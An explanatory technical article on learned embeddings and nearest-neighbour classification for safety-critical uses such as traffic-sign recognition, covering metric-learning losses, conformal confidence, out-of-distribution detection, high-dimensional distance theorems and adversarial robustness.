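# Similarity learning and nearest-neighbour classification in safety-critical systems: what distance in a learned embedding can show

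## How similarity-based classifiers use distance

Similarity learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from examples how alike two inputs are. Nearest-neighbour classification, an older method, gives a new input the label of the stored examples most like it. Many engineers combine the two. A trained neural network, called the encoder, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The system then measures how far that embedding is from the embeddings of the stored examples, which are called the reference set. In safety-critical settings such as driving, designers use this distance to choose a label, estimate how much to trust it, and detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. These uses assume that distance between embeddings reflects something about the inputs themselves, which training only partly ensures.

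### A traffic sign, from image to decision

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, built such a classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of road-sign photographs in 43 classes. They scaled every photograph to 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 27,648 numbers in total. Their encoder, a convolutional network, reduces these to an embedding of 128 numbers. Before the system goes into use, it runs the training photographs through the encoder and stores the resulting vectors with their labels. When the camera captures a new sign, the system computes the image's embedding, finds the closest stored vectors, and uses their labels to classify the sign.

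That last step is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Weinberger and Saul, 2009) describes as one of the oldest and simplest methods of pattern classification. The reference set holds vectors v₁, …, vₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. For a new vector v, the rule computes every distance d(v, vᵢ), selects the k vectors with the smallest distances, and returns their most common label. With k = 1, it copies the label of the single closest example. A larger k protects against one mislabelled or atypical neighbour but puts rare classes at a disadvantage. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021), a companion paper on the same signs, sets k to 40. A class with 15 stored images could then supply at most 15 of the 40 votes, however well the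 new sign matched them.

There are two usual ways to measure closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between two vectors, ‖u − v‖ = √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)². Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and takes no account of their lengths: (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 and a Euclidean distance of 9. The disagreement vanishes once every vector has length one. Expanding the square gives

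‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so the stored vector with the highest cosine is also the one at the smallest Euclidean distance, and both measures pick the same neighbours. Squared distances then run from 0, for vectors in the same direction, to 4, for opposite ones.

Comparing raw pixels would be slower, use more memory and group the signs badly. In the companion paper, a 40-neighbour search took 654 milliseconds and 8.9 gigabytes of memory over raw pixels, compared with about half a millisecond and 70 megabytes over embeddings. Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured the grouping with the silhouette, a score from −1 to 1 that is negative when an image is closer, on average, to some other class than to its own. Raw pixels scored −0.23 on validation images, and the best encoder scored 0.72.

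The original classifier got 98.6% right on individual test photographs and 94.8% on video sequences of a vehicle approaching a sign. More of the mistakes on video came in the early frames, where the sign is small and coarse. The way Boursinos and Koutsoukos split the data probably widened this gap. They held out whole sequences for the video test, but they seem to have drawn the individual test frames at random from the same pool as the training frames. If so, many test frames had a nearly identical frame from the same video in the reference set, which made a short distance easy to get. Classifying a sign that the car has never passed before is harder and closer to what driving involves.

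The reference set can consist of template images instead of training photographs. *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017) describes a system that compares a photographed sign with templates, which lets it recognise classes it was not trained on. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) reports a more limited use, in which a learned embedding ranks templates by similarity and a human annotator chooses among them.

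### How training sets the distances

Metric learning means training the encoder so that examples labelled as similar lie close together and others lie apart. Its loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to lower, is designed to shape these distances. Engineers can also get an embedding from a network trained only to name classes, by taking the vectors it computes in its second-to-last layer. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) remarks that researchers often treat the distances between such vectors as a side effect of classification.

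Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced the contrastive loss, which works on pairs. Write D for the distance between the two embeddings, and set Y = 0 for a similar pair and Y = 1 for a dissimilar one. Then

L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

A similar pair adds more to the loss the farther apart its two inputs are, while a dissimilar pair adds to the loss only if its distance is below the margin m. With m = 1, two different signs at distance 0.4 add 0.18 to the loss, and at distance 1 or more they add nothing. The term for dissimilar pairs is necessary because, as Hadsell and colleagues point out, training on similar pairs alone can bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same vector.

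The triplet loss compares one distance with another. Each training item consists of an anchor, a positive of the same class and a negative of a different class, with embeddings a, p and n. In the form that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used for face recognition, every embedding has length one and

L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α)

The loss is zero when the anchor's squared distance to the negative exceeds its squared distance to the positive by at least the margin α.

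For example, a triplet might have anchor a = (1, 0), positive p = (0.8, 0.6) and negative n = (0, 1), with a margin of 0.2, as in FaceNet. The squared distance from the anchor is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 to the positive and 1² + 1² = 2 to the negative. The loss is max(0, 0.4 − 2 + 0.2) = 0, so training makes no adjustment for this triplet. If the negative were at (0.8, −0.6), as close to the anchor as the positive is, the loss would be 0.2 and training would push the two classes apart.

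Suppose that a fourth image, absent from the training set, shows a sign from another country, and that the encoder puts it at (1, 0), exactly on the anchor. The loss is still zero, because it is calculated only from the training images. The position of any other image depends on weights that were adjusted for those training images. That position is often sensible, which is why these classifiers can work on new photographs, but the loss does not measure whether it is.

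Even within the training set, training covers only some of the possible triplets. The companion paper's split leaves about 19,000 training photographs, which would form some 160 billion triplets if the 43 classes were equal in size. Most of these contribute nothing to training because they already satisfy the margin. Boursinos and Koutsoukos therefore pick, for each anchor, the farthest image of the same class and then negatives that are closer to the anchor than that image. Schroff and colleagues search for difficult negatives within batches of around 1,800 faces. They avoid the hardest ones early in training because those can make the encoder give every face the same vector.

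### Different inputs at distance zero

In mathematics, a metric is a distance with four properties, which Weinberger and Saul list: it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, it is never longer than a detour through a third point, and it is zero only between a point and itself. A pseudometric has the first three properties but can also be zero between two different points.

A learned distance is of this weaker kind. The system computes d(f(x), f(x′)), where f is the encoder, so the distance is zero whenever f maps two inputs to the same vector. A linear encoder does this to some different inputs when its matrix lacks full column rank. For example, an encoder that keeps only the first coordinate puts (3, 1) and (3, 9) at distance zero. The traffic-sign encoder must also map some different photographs to the same embedding, because there are far more possible photographs than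 possible embeddings. A photograph takes 221,184 bits at 8 bits per colour value, while an embedding of 128 numbers at 32 bits each takes 4,096.

Much of this loss of detail is deliberate. Hadsell and colleagues trained an encoder on handwritten 4s and 9s, including copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they chose similar pairs by pixel distance alone, the embeddings fell into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When they also labelled shifted copies as similar, the copies of each digit packed together regardless of position. A traffic-sign encoder should likewise discard brightness and tilt. But an encoder can also discard a difference that matters, so that clearly different inputs get nearly the same embedding. This is called feature collapse.

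### Label, confidence and alarm

Choosing a label takes only an order among the stored examples. Doubling every distance would leave the nearest neighbours, and so the label, unchanged.

To estimate confidence, Boursinos and Koutsoukos used conformal prediction in their companion paper. This statistical method returns a set of plausible labels. For each candidate label, they compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the new sign fits. One version divides the distance to the class's centroid (the average of its stored vectors) by the distance to the nearest other centroid. They then calculate the p-value, which is the share of calibration images (labelled photographs kept out of training) whose scores are at least as high. The label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds a chosen error rate ε.

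For one photograph of a 60 km/h sign, the candidate set contained the limits 50, 60 and 80 when ε was between 0.001 and 0.004. It contained 50 and 60 when ε was between 0.004 and 0.006, and only the correct limit, 60, when ε was between 0.006 and about 0.012. A single label is treated as a confident prediction, while several labels trigger an alarm and require human intervention. An empty set means that no label fits, perhaps because the input is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different source or class than the training data.

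If new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration images, the method guarantees that the set omits the true label in at most a fraction ε of cases, whatever score the designer picks. A poor embedding then produces large sets and many alarms, but no extra errors. The bound holds only on average over all inputs from that distribution and does not cover inputs from any other.

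*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) derives a worst-case rule for setting confidence when inputs can come from anywhere. The rule combines the model's prediction, which is trusted for familiar inputs, with an even spread over the classes for unfamiliar ones, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. With 43 road signs, an even spread gives each about 2.3%. If a model puts 98% on "60 km/h" and the probability that the photograph is familiar is one half, the combined confidence in that sign is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.023, or about 50%. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since it allows for the most damaging true label wherever the model has no data. It also needs an estimate of familiarity, which Liu and colleagues base on distance from the training data.

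*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives an intuitive reason for using distance to estimate uncertainty. Adding a point to the training set should reduce the uncertainty about it, and also reduces its distance to the training data. The paper adds that the feature space must be suitable. A small distance also doesn't imply certainty, because a smudged sign that might read 50 or 60 can be close to stored examples of both.

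Unfamiliar inputs can be detected without labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale all embeddings to length one and measure the distance from a new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. They reject the input if this distance exceeds a threshold, which they typically set so that 95% of in-distribution data passes. An older approach uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to a class mean with each direction rescaled by how much the training data vary along it, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the data vary less. These detectors treat each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but the embeddings that Sun and colleagues examined failed a statistical test for that shape.

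### Four assumptions

Label agreement is the assumption that inputs close together in the embedding space have the same true label. Weinberger and Saul build their method on the observation that the nearest-neighbour rule is right when the neighbours share the label of the new example. They add that a class need not form one tight cluster for this, and the traffic-sign results support them. An ordinary classifier's embedding had a silhouette of only 0.24, against 0.72 for the best metric-learned one. But when scores were based on the single nearest neighbour, the ordinary embedding needed an ε of only 0.003 to leave no calibration image with more than one label, while the metric-learned embedding needed 0.035. When scores were based on centroids, the ranking reversed, with 0.182 for the ordinary embedding and 0.038 for the metric-learned one. Tight clusters help a system that stores only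 averages, but they aren't necessary for one that stores every example.

Stability means that a small change to an input moves its embedding only a little if the true label stays the same. For example, dirt on a sign should not move the sign's image into another class. The most severe test is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the system err. Stability can fail even when label agreement holds, because the altered image may land among neighbours that are all correctly labelled as a different class.

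Novelty as distance is the assumption that inputs unlike the training data land far from the reference set. Sun and colleagues identify it as the working assumption of distance-based detection. The foreign sign with the same embedding as the anchor violates this assumption without increasing the triplet loss.

Common scale is the assumption that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in the space, so one threshold works for all inputs. Suppose that stop signs lie within 0.1 of one another, while photographs of some warning sign are typically 0.5 apart. A threshold of 0.3 then rejects many genuine warning signs and accepts strange objects that land near the stop signs. The distance to the kth neighbour also depends on class size. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 on one dataset. If a class had only 30 stored examples, even an input that matched it perfectly would have its fiftieth neighbour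 outside the class, farther away.

| Assumption | Choosing a label | Expressing confidence | Flagging unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Stability | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Novelty as distance | Not needed if every input belongs to a known class | Needed if unfamiliar inputs can occur | Needed |
| Common scale | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

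Confidence depends on scores having the same scale throughout the space, because the system compares a score from one region with calibration scores from all the others. If the scale varies, conformal prediction still keeps the average error rate at its intended level, but the rate for a particular sign may differ from that level. A designer who cares more about stop signs than parking signs therefore has reason to examine each class separately.

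### Bounds on stretching and shrinking

Stability and novelty as distance have a mathematical counterpart. A Lipschitz bound limits how much an encoder can stretch distances, and a bi-Lipschitz bound also limits how much it can shrink them. For constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, an input distance d_X and all inputs x and x′,

L₁ · d_X(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d_X(x, x′)

With L₂ = 5, a change of size 0.01 in the input moves the embedding by at most 0.05. With L₁ = 0.1, two inputs at distance 10 must be at least 1 apart in the embedding. According to the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), too much shrinking causes feature collapse, and too much stretching lets a small change in the input alter the embedding drastically. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) lists the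 bi-Lipschitz constraint among the properties it would require of a certified system. The constraint still gives only a loose common scale, because with these constants, equal input distances can become embedding distances that differ by up to a factor of 50.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the constraint uses a fixed distance between inputs, d_X, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Pixel distance is a poor choice for traffic signs. Photographs of a 50 sign and a 60 sign in the same light differ in few pixels but must be separated in the embedding, while photographs of one sign at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel but should stay close together. The traffic-sign encoder also cannot satisfy the lower bound over all possible photographs, because some different photographs share an embedding and any positive L₁ requires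 their embeddings to differ.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the distance d_X reflects meaningful differences, so that two sentences are close if they mean similar things. The certification framework also refers to semantic distance. But an engineer who could compute such a distance directly would already have most of what the encoder was supposed to provide.

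### Scoring an alarm

Researchers usually judge a detector of unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs by two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector rates a random out-of-distribution input as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. FPR@95, the false positive rate, is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

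The same detector can look much better by AUROC than by FPR@95. Suppose 20 familiar signs are at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 from the reference set, and four unfamiliar objects are at 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The object is farther away than the sign in 10 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 68 of the 80 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A threshold of 19 accepts 95% of the signs but also two of the four objects, so FPR@95 is 50%.

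Both numbers also leave out how often unfamiliar inputs occur. At the 95% threshold, a car that passes 1,000 ordinary signs raises about 50 false alarms. If it also passes two unfamiliar objects and detects both, about 50 of its 52 alarms are false.

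## Theorems on nearest neighbours in many dimensions

Most of the mathematical theory of nearest neighbours is older than learned embeddings. It describes how well the nearest-neighbour rule can perform in a given space with a given distance, so applying it to an embedding means treating the encoder as fixed. The theory includes a guarantee about errors, several warnings about high dimensions, and conditions under which those warnings don't apply.

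### At most twice the lowest possible error

Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier has some error rate, R. For two classes, Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the error rate of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule converges to a value between R and 2R(1 − R) as the number of stored examples grows without limit. *Convergence of the nearest neighbor rule* (1971) restates and extends this result. If R is 5%, the limiting error rate is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. For M classes the upper bound is R(2 − MR/(M − 1)), which is about 9.7% for 43 classes of road sign and the same R.

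With unlimited data, the nearest stored example lies very close to the new input, so both have the same probability p of belonging to the first class. The rule errs when their labels differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The best classifier picks the likelier class and errs with probability r, the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the nearest-neighbour error there equals 2r(1 − r). The average over all inputs is 2R(1 − R) minus twice the variance of r, so the error reaches the ceiling only if all inputs are equally ambiguous. If one input in ten is equally likely to belong to either class and the other nine are certain, R is again 5%, but the nearest-neighbour error is also 5%.

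Using more neighbours can close the remaining gap. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) note in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that the error converges to R if k grows without limit while k/n approaches zero, where n is the number of stored examples.

The guarantee holds only if new inputs and stored examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, class probabilities change smoothly across the input space, and the data are unlimited. For a finite reference set, *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives an upper bound equal to the classical bound plus an extra term. Wang and colleagues point out that no single rate of convergence holds for all data distributions.

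High dimension is one reason convergence can be slow. If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵈ times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions and about 3 × 10³⁸ times as many in 128. The traffic-sign system stores about 19,000 photographs and uses 128 numbers per embedding, so it can have close neighbours only if its embeddings occupy far fewer than 128 dimensions.

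### When all distances become alike

High dimension can also remove the contrast between near and far. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a theorem about this effect, which later researchers call distance concentration. Let D be the distance between a random query and a random data point in m dimensions, and let p be any positive constant. If

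Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0 as m → ∞

then for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest of n data points is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest one tends to 1. The number n stays fixed while m grows.

To see why, we can divide each value of Dᵖ by its mean. The scaled values have mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero, so all n of them approach 1. The ratio of the smallest and largest values therefore tends to 1.

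Points with independent standard normal coordinates (Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1) meet the condition. The difference between two such points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is

√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d)

This relative spread is 1 at d = 2, 0.0625 at d = 512 and 0.031 at d = 2,048. At d = 512, the farthest of a million such points is only about 1.3 times as far from a typical query as the nearest.

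The effect is already strong at 20 dimensions. In simulations by Beyer and colleagues with a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. A data set in which every coordinate was correlated with every other behaved almost the same as one with independent coordinates, so correlation alone did not prevent the effect. But points on a two-dimensional plane kept the contrast between near and far found in two-dimensional data, even when 100 coordinates described them.

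Clusters are another exception, and metric learning is meant to produce them. Suppose the centres of the sign classes are standard normal points in 512 dimensions, and each photograph deviates from its centre by normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 in every coordinate. The squared distance between two photographs of the same class then has a mean of 256 and a standard deviation of 16. For two photographs of different classes, the mean is 1,280 and the standard deviation is 80. Each group of distances is concentrated around its own mean, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

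This works only for a query that falls inside a cluster. Beyer and colleagues warn that for other queries, choosing the nearest cluster suffers the same loss of contrast as choosing the nearest point. The label of an unfamiliar object's nearest neighbour may then be close to arbitrary. The distance to that neighbour can still be useful, because an object positioned as if it were the centre of a new class would be much farther from every stored photograph than photographs of the same sign are from each other.

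### Data with few underlying factors

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse. If the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest tends to 1, the relative variance in Beyer's condition tends to 0. They assume a sample large enough for the mean of Dᵖ to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. So if the relative variance does not tend to 0, the distances do not concentrate, however many coordinates the data have.

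Whether the relative variance shrinks depends on how the coordinates vary together. The variance of a squared distance over m coordinates is a sum of m² covariances, and its squared mean is a sum of m² products. If the coordinates are independent, only m of the covariances are nonzero, so the ratio of variance to squared mean falls in proportion to 1/m. If most coordinates depend on the same few factors, the variance can grow as fast as the squared mean, and the ratio may not shrink.

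Durrant and Kabán worked this out for latent-factor models, in which a few unobserved quantities generate all the coordinates. With a single factor y, the i-th coordinate is xᵢ = aᵢy + δᵢ, where aᵢ is a constant and δᵢ is independent noise with mean zero. As m grows, the relative variance of the squared length approaches

Var(y²) / (E[y²] + ΣE[δᵢ²]/Σaᵢ²)²

If y and the noise are standard normal and every aᵢ is 1, this limit equals 2/(1 + 1)² = 0.5 for any large number of coordinates. For 512 independent normal coordinates, the relative variance is 2/512, or 0.004. If a tenth of the coordinates respond to the factor, the limit falls to 2/(1 + 10)², or 0.017. Irrelevant coordinates therefore reduce the relative variance more than a large number of coordinates does by itself.

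This matters for embeddings because their intrinsic dimension, loosely the number of independent directions in which they vary, may be far smaller than the number of values in each one. If embeddings of 512 numbers varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, their relative spread would be √(2/10), or 0.45, instead of 0.0625. If the variances λᵢ along the principal directions are unequal and the data are normal, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² replaces d in √(2/d). An engineer can calculate this number from the stored embeddings, though it is a rough guide when the data are not normal.

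A low intrinsic dimension isn't necessary to prevent distances from concentrating. In one simulation, Durrant and Kabán increased the number of independent factors into the hundreds without causing concentration, because each factor affected many coordinates and the factors' effects overlapped. When they made the effects orthogonal, distances concentrated as the number of factors rose. A low intrinsic dimension can also be a safety problem, because the missing directions may include the one in which an unfamiliar object differs from familiar ones.

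Durrant and Kabán also examined real data. In a collection of research papers with 13,649 word-count coordinates, distances were well spread. They were much less spread in a set of tumour samples with 9,857 gene measurements, which earlier work had found almost impossible to classify. For every tumour sample, half of the others were at a squared distance no more than 1.67 times that of its nearest neighbour. The comparison fits their theory, but the text collection had 1,740 papers and the tumour set had only 25 samples. A larger collection tends to contain closer neighbours, and this alone raises the contrast in distances.

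The nearest neighbour can still be correct even when distances concentrate strongly. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) studied a query x with two candidate neighbours, y and z, where y is truly the closer one. Independent noise of equal strength disturbs every coordinate of all three points. Whether the observed order remains correct depends on the gap between the true squared distances, ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖². If this gap grows more slowly than √d, the probability that the observed order is correct tends to 1/2 as d increases. If it grows faster, that probability tends to 1, provided the true difference in any single coordinate stays bounded.

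Suppose x and y are truly identical, z differs from them by 0.5 in every coordinate, and the noise is standard normal. The observed distance to z is then only about 6% longer than the distance to y, whatever the dimension. The formula that Vandaele and colleagues derived for large d gives these chances of finding the right neighbour:

| Dimensions | Relative spread of squared distance between pure-noise points | Chance that y is observed as closer |
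|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.354 | 61% |
| 128 | 0.125 | 78% |
| 512 | 0.063 | 93% |
| 2,048 | 0.031 | 99.9% |

Concentration and accuracy rise together here because every added coordinate carries some signal. In raw photographs of 50 and 60 signs, most added pixels would show background, and the gap would barely grow. A real reference set also contains thousands of wrong candidates, any of which might be closer than the right one by chance, so correct classification requires a larger gap than in this two-candidate example.

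### Hubs in the reference set

Nearest neighbours can also be very unevenly distributed among the stored examples. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how often each point x in a data set is among the k nearest neighbours of the other points, a number written Nₖ(x). Its average is always k, since every point has exactly k nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, however, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while points called antihubs are among those of few or none.

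They measured this imbalance by skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows with a long tail of high counts. For 10,000 random points, k = 5 and Euclidean distance, they found:

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

Hubs form near the centre of the data. In any dimension, a central point is closer to the other points, on average, than most points are. This hardly matters in three dimensions, because most points have some neighbour very close to them. In 100 dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so being slightly closer than average can make a point a near neighbour of many others. For standard normal data with d = 100, a point at the usual distance from the centre is on average about 14.1 from the others, while a point two standard deviations closer to the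 centre is about 13.2 from them. That gap of 0.9 is as large as the standard deviation of the distances from a single point. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normal data, the gap keeps growing with dimension once the dimension is high enough.

Radovanović and colleagues also found hubs in most of the 50 real data sets they examined. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension. One set of handwritten digits had 216 coordinates, an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 8.5 and a skewness of 0.83. When they shuffled the values within each coordinate, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, the skewness rose to 5.49. A low intrinsic dimension therefore protects against hubs as well as concentration. In real data, which usually form several clusters, the hubs tended to lie near the cluster centres.

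Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares angles, does not reliably prevent hubs. Cosine distance produced no hubs for normally distributed data centred on the origin, where no direction is more central than another. But the most skewed real data set, a collection of film reviews with a skewness of 8.8, was measured with cosine distance.

A hub harms a reference set when its label is wrong for the inputs around it. In a set of 10,000 examples with k = 5, the average example is a neighbour of five others, but a hub may be a neighbour of 500, so a wrong label on the hub affects a hundred times as many decisions. Radovanović and colleagues tested the effect by giving less weight to the votes of points that were often neighbours of points from a different class. This improved the k-nearest-neighbour rule on the six data sets for which they report the comparison.

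The total number of wrong-class neighbours had almost no correlation with intrinsic dimension (0.03) and depended much more on how far the classes overlapped within clusters. But high dimension tended to concentrate the wrong votes on the hubs. An engineer can therefore find many of the most damaging examples by computing Nₖ for the whole reference set and checking the labels of the examples with the highest values. Antihubs are also worth checking, because a rare but genuine kind of sign may be in the reference set and still almost never affect a decision.

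### How far an input must move to change its label

An accurate classifier may still mislabel inputs that someone has altered. Wang and colleagues define the robustness radius at an input as the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They define astuteness at radius r as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a robustness radius of at least r. Their theory covers two classes and Euclidean distance.

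For any fixed k, the robustness radius of the k-nearest-neighbour rule provably shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, at every input where both labels have a positive probability. This result assumes that the data have a density and that the probability of each label varies continuously. More data divide the area around the input into more patches, each with its own k nearest examples. Eventually the k nearest examples all belong to the first class in one nearby patch and all to the second class in another, so a tiny move can produce either label. Cover and Hart's bound still holds in this region, so the rule can be accurate there even as its robustness radius approaches zero.

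How soon this happens depends heavily on k. If 5% of examples near an input carry the minority label, a single neighbour has that label one time in 20, and a majority of five neighbours has it about one time in 860. For 40 neighbours, the number used for traffic signs, the chance that at least half have it is below one in a trillion. With labels this consistent, no realistic reference set would contain enough patches for the limit to matter. The limit matters far more with k = 1, or near a boundary where the labels are nearly balanced.

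Wang and colleagues prove that the robust region approaches that of the best possible classifier when k is at least of the order of √(dn log n). For d = 128 and n = 19,000, this expression is about 4,900, before multiplication by an unspecified constant. An average class in the traffic-sign set has only about 440 stored photographs, so a vote among 4,900 neighbours would mostly count photographs from other classes. Wang and colleagues consider such values of k too high for practical use and leave open whether robustness requires them.

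They therefore propose to remove examples from the reference set and then use only the single nearest neighbour. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each stored example, look at its 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest neighbours, where Δ sets how clear their majority must be and δ is the tolerated chance of error. Assign a confident label only if the share of one class exceeds ½ + Δ.
2. Mark the example for keeping if its own label matches its confident label and every stored example within a chosen distance r has that same confident label.
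3. Keep the largest possible set that includes all marked examples and has no two examples of different classes within r of each other.

In dense regions where one class clearly dominates, the pruned rule has a guaranteed robustness radius with high probability, and the designer controls that radius through r. The ordinary one-nearest-neighbour rule has such a guarantee only where the label is certain.

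Wang and colleagues tested the method on three small problems. It resisted attacks better than ordinary and adversarially trained nearest-neighbour rules on a two-dimensional synthetic data set and on a task with seven shell measurements. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixels and 2,000 training examples, it was slightly worse against small alterations and better against large ones. These tests give only an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack might succeed where the ones they tried failed.

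Pruning may also have a drawback in safety-critical use. With the experiments' settings (Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1) and 2,000 examples, the first step checks about 157 neighbours and requires more than 95% of them to agree. A class with 15 stored images could never reach that share, so the algorithm would not mark any of its images for keeping and could remove those close to a larger class.

A geometric argument also favours nearest neighbours. Many adversarial examples seem to leave the surface on which natural data lie. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's claim that nearest-neighbour rules resist such examples because the region closest to each stored example extends outwards from that surface. It also mentions a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, robustness is related to the intrinsic dimension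 of the data. Wang and colleagues describe the Amsaleg group's finding that attacks become more effective as intrinsic dimension rises.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an experiment on handwritten digits that supports the geometric argument for a fixed distance. Alterations that reduced a robustly trained neural network to 0% accuracy left a nearest-neighbour classifier at 78%. Digits altered specifically to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier began to look like the target class. A person might change their answer too, so a successful attack of this kind is weaker evidence of a defect.

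### From a given distance to a learned one

These theorems can all apply to an embedding, but only to the information the encoder keeps. The R in Cover and Hart's bound becomes the lowest error achievable from the embedding, which may be higher than the lowest achievable from the photograph. Suppose speed-limit signs for 50 and 60 are equally common and together make up a tenth of all signs. If an encoder gives both the same embedding, R is at least 5%, even if every photograph is perfectly legible and no matter how many examples are stored.

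The theorems assume that stored and new embeddings follow the same distribution. This may not hold if the reference set consists of the photographs used to train the encoder, because training fits the encoder to those photographs only. An engineer can avoid this problem by training the encoder on one set of photographs and using another as the reference set. The encoder then doesn't depend on the reference photographs, so the theory applies to the embeddings it produces.

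A robustness radius in the embedding also has to be converted into a radius in the input space. If an embedding can move by 0.5 before its label changes and the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most 5, any change to the input smaller than 0.1 leaves the label unchanged. Without a limit on stretching, the radius in the embedding does not guarantee that the label will survive a small change to the photograph. The experiment with handwritten digits compared pixels directly, so it had no encoder to attack.

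The theorems are weakest on unfamiliar inputs. Cover and Hart's bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the stored examples. Beyer's theorem allows queries from a different distribution, but using it requires specifying where in the space those queries lie, which depends on the encoder. Two encoders that classify every training photograph identically can place a foreign road sign at different distances from the reference set, for instance because one stretches a direction that the other compresses.

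## Proofs about whether training fixes the distances

Two equally accurate encoders can differ in their distances, and how much depends on the loss used to train them. An ordinary classifier's loss is the same for a large family of distances. Contrastive training can in theory narrow that family to one, but only under assumptions that are hard to check on real data.

### Same outputs, different neighbours

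Most neural classifiers end in a linear layer, a matrix W that multiplies the embedding z to give one score per class. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every embedding z with Az, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The scores stay the same, because

(WA⁻¹)(Az) = Wz

The distances usually change. Suppose a new sign has the embedding q = (1, 1), and the reference set contains a 50 sign at a = (1, 0) and a 60 sign at b = (0.2, 1). The matrix A = diag(4, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by 4, so q, a and b become (4, 1), (4, 0) and (0.8, 1).

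| | Distance q to a | Distance q to b | Cosine of q and a | Cosine of q and b | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 | b |
| After | 1 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | a |

The nearest-neighbour label changes from 60 to 50 by either measure. One class's row in W changes from (1, 2) to (0.25, 2), but its score for the new sign is still 3. Accuracy and the usual classification loss depend only on the scores, so they are the same for both versions.

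Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a physicist's term for a change of coordinates with no observable effect. Multiplying the embeddings by a matrix A changes the squared distance between u and v to (u − v)ᵀAᵀA(u − v), so A preserves all distances only if it is a rotation or reflection.

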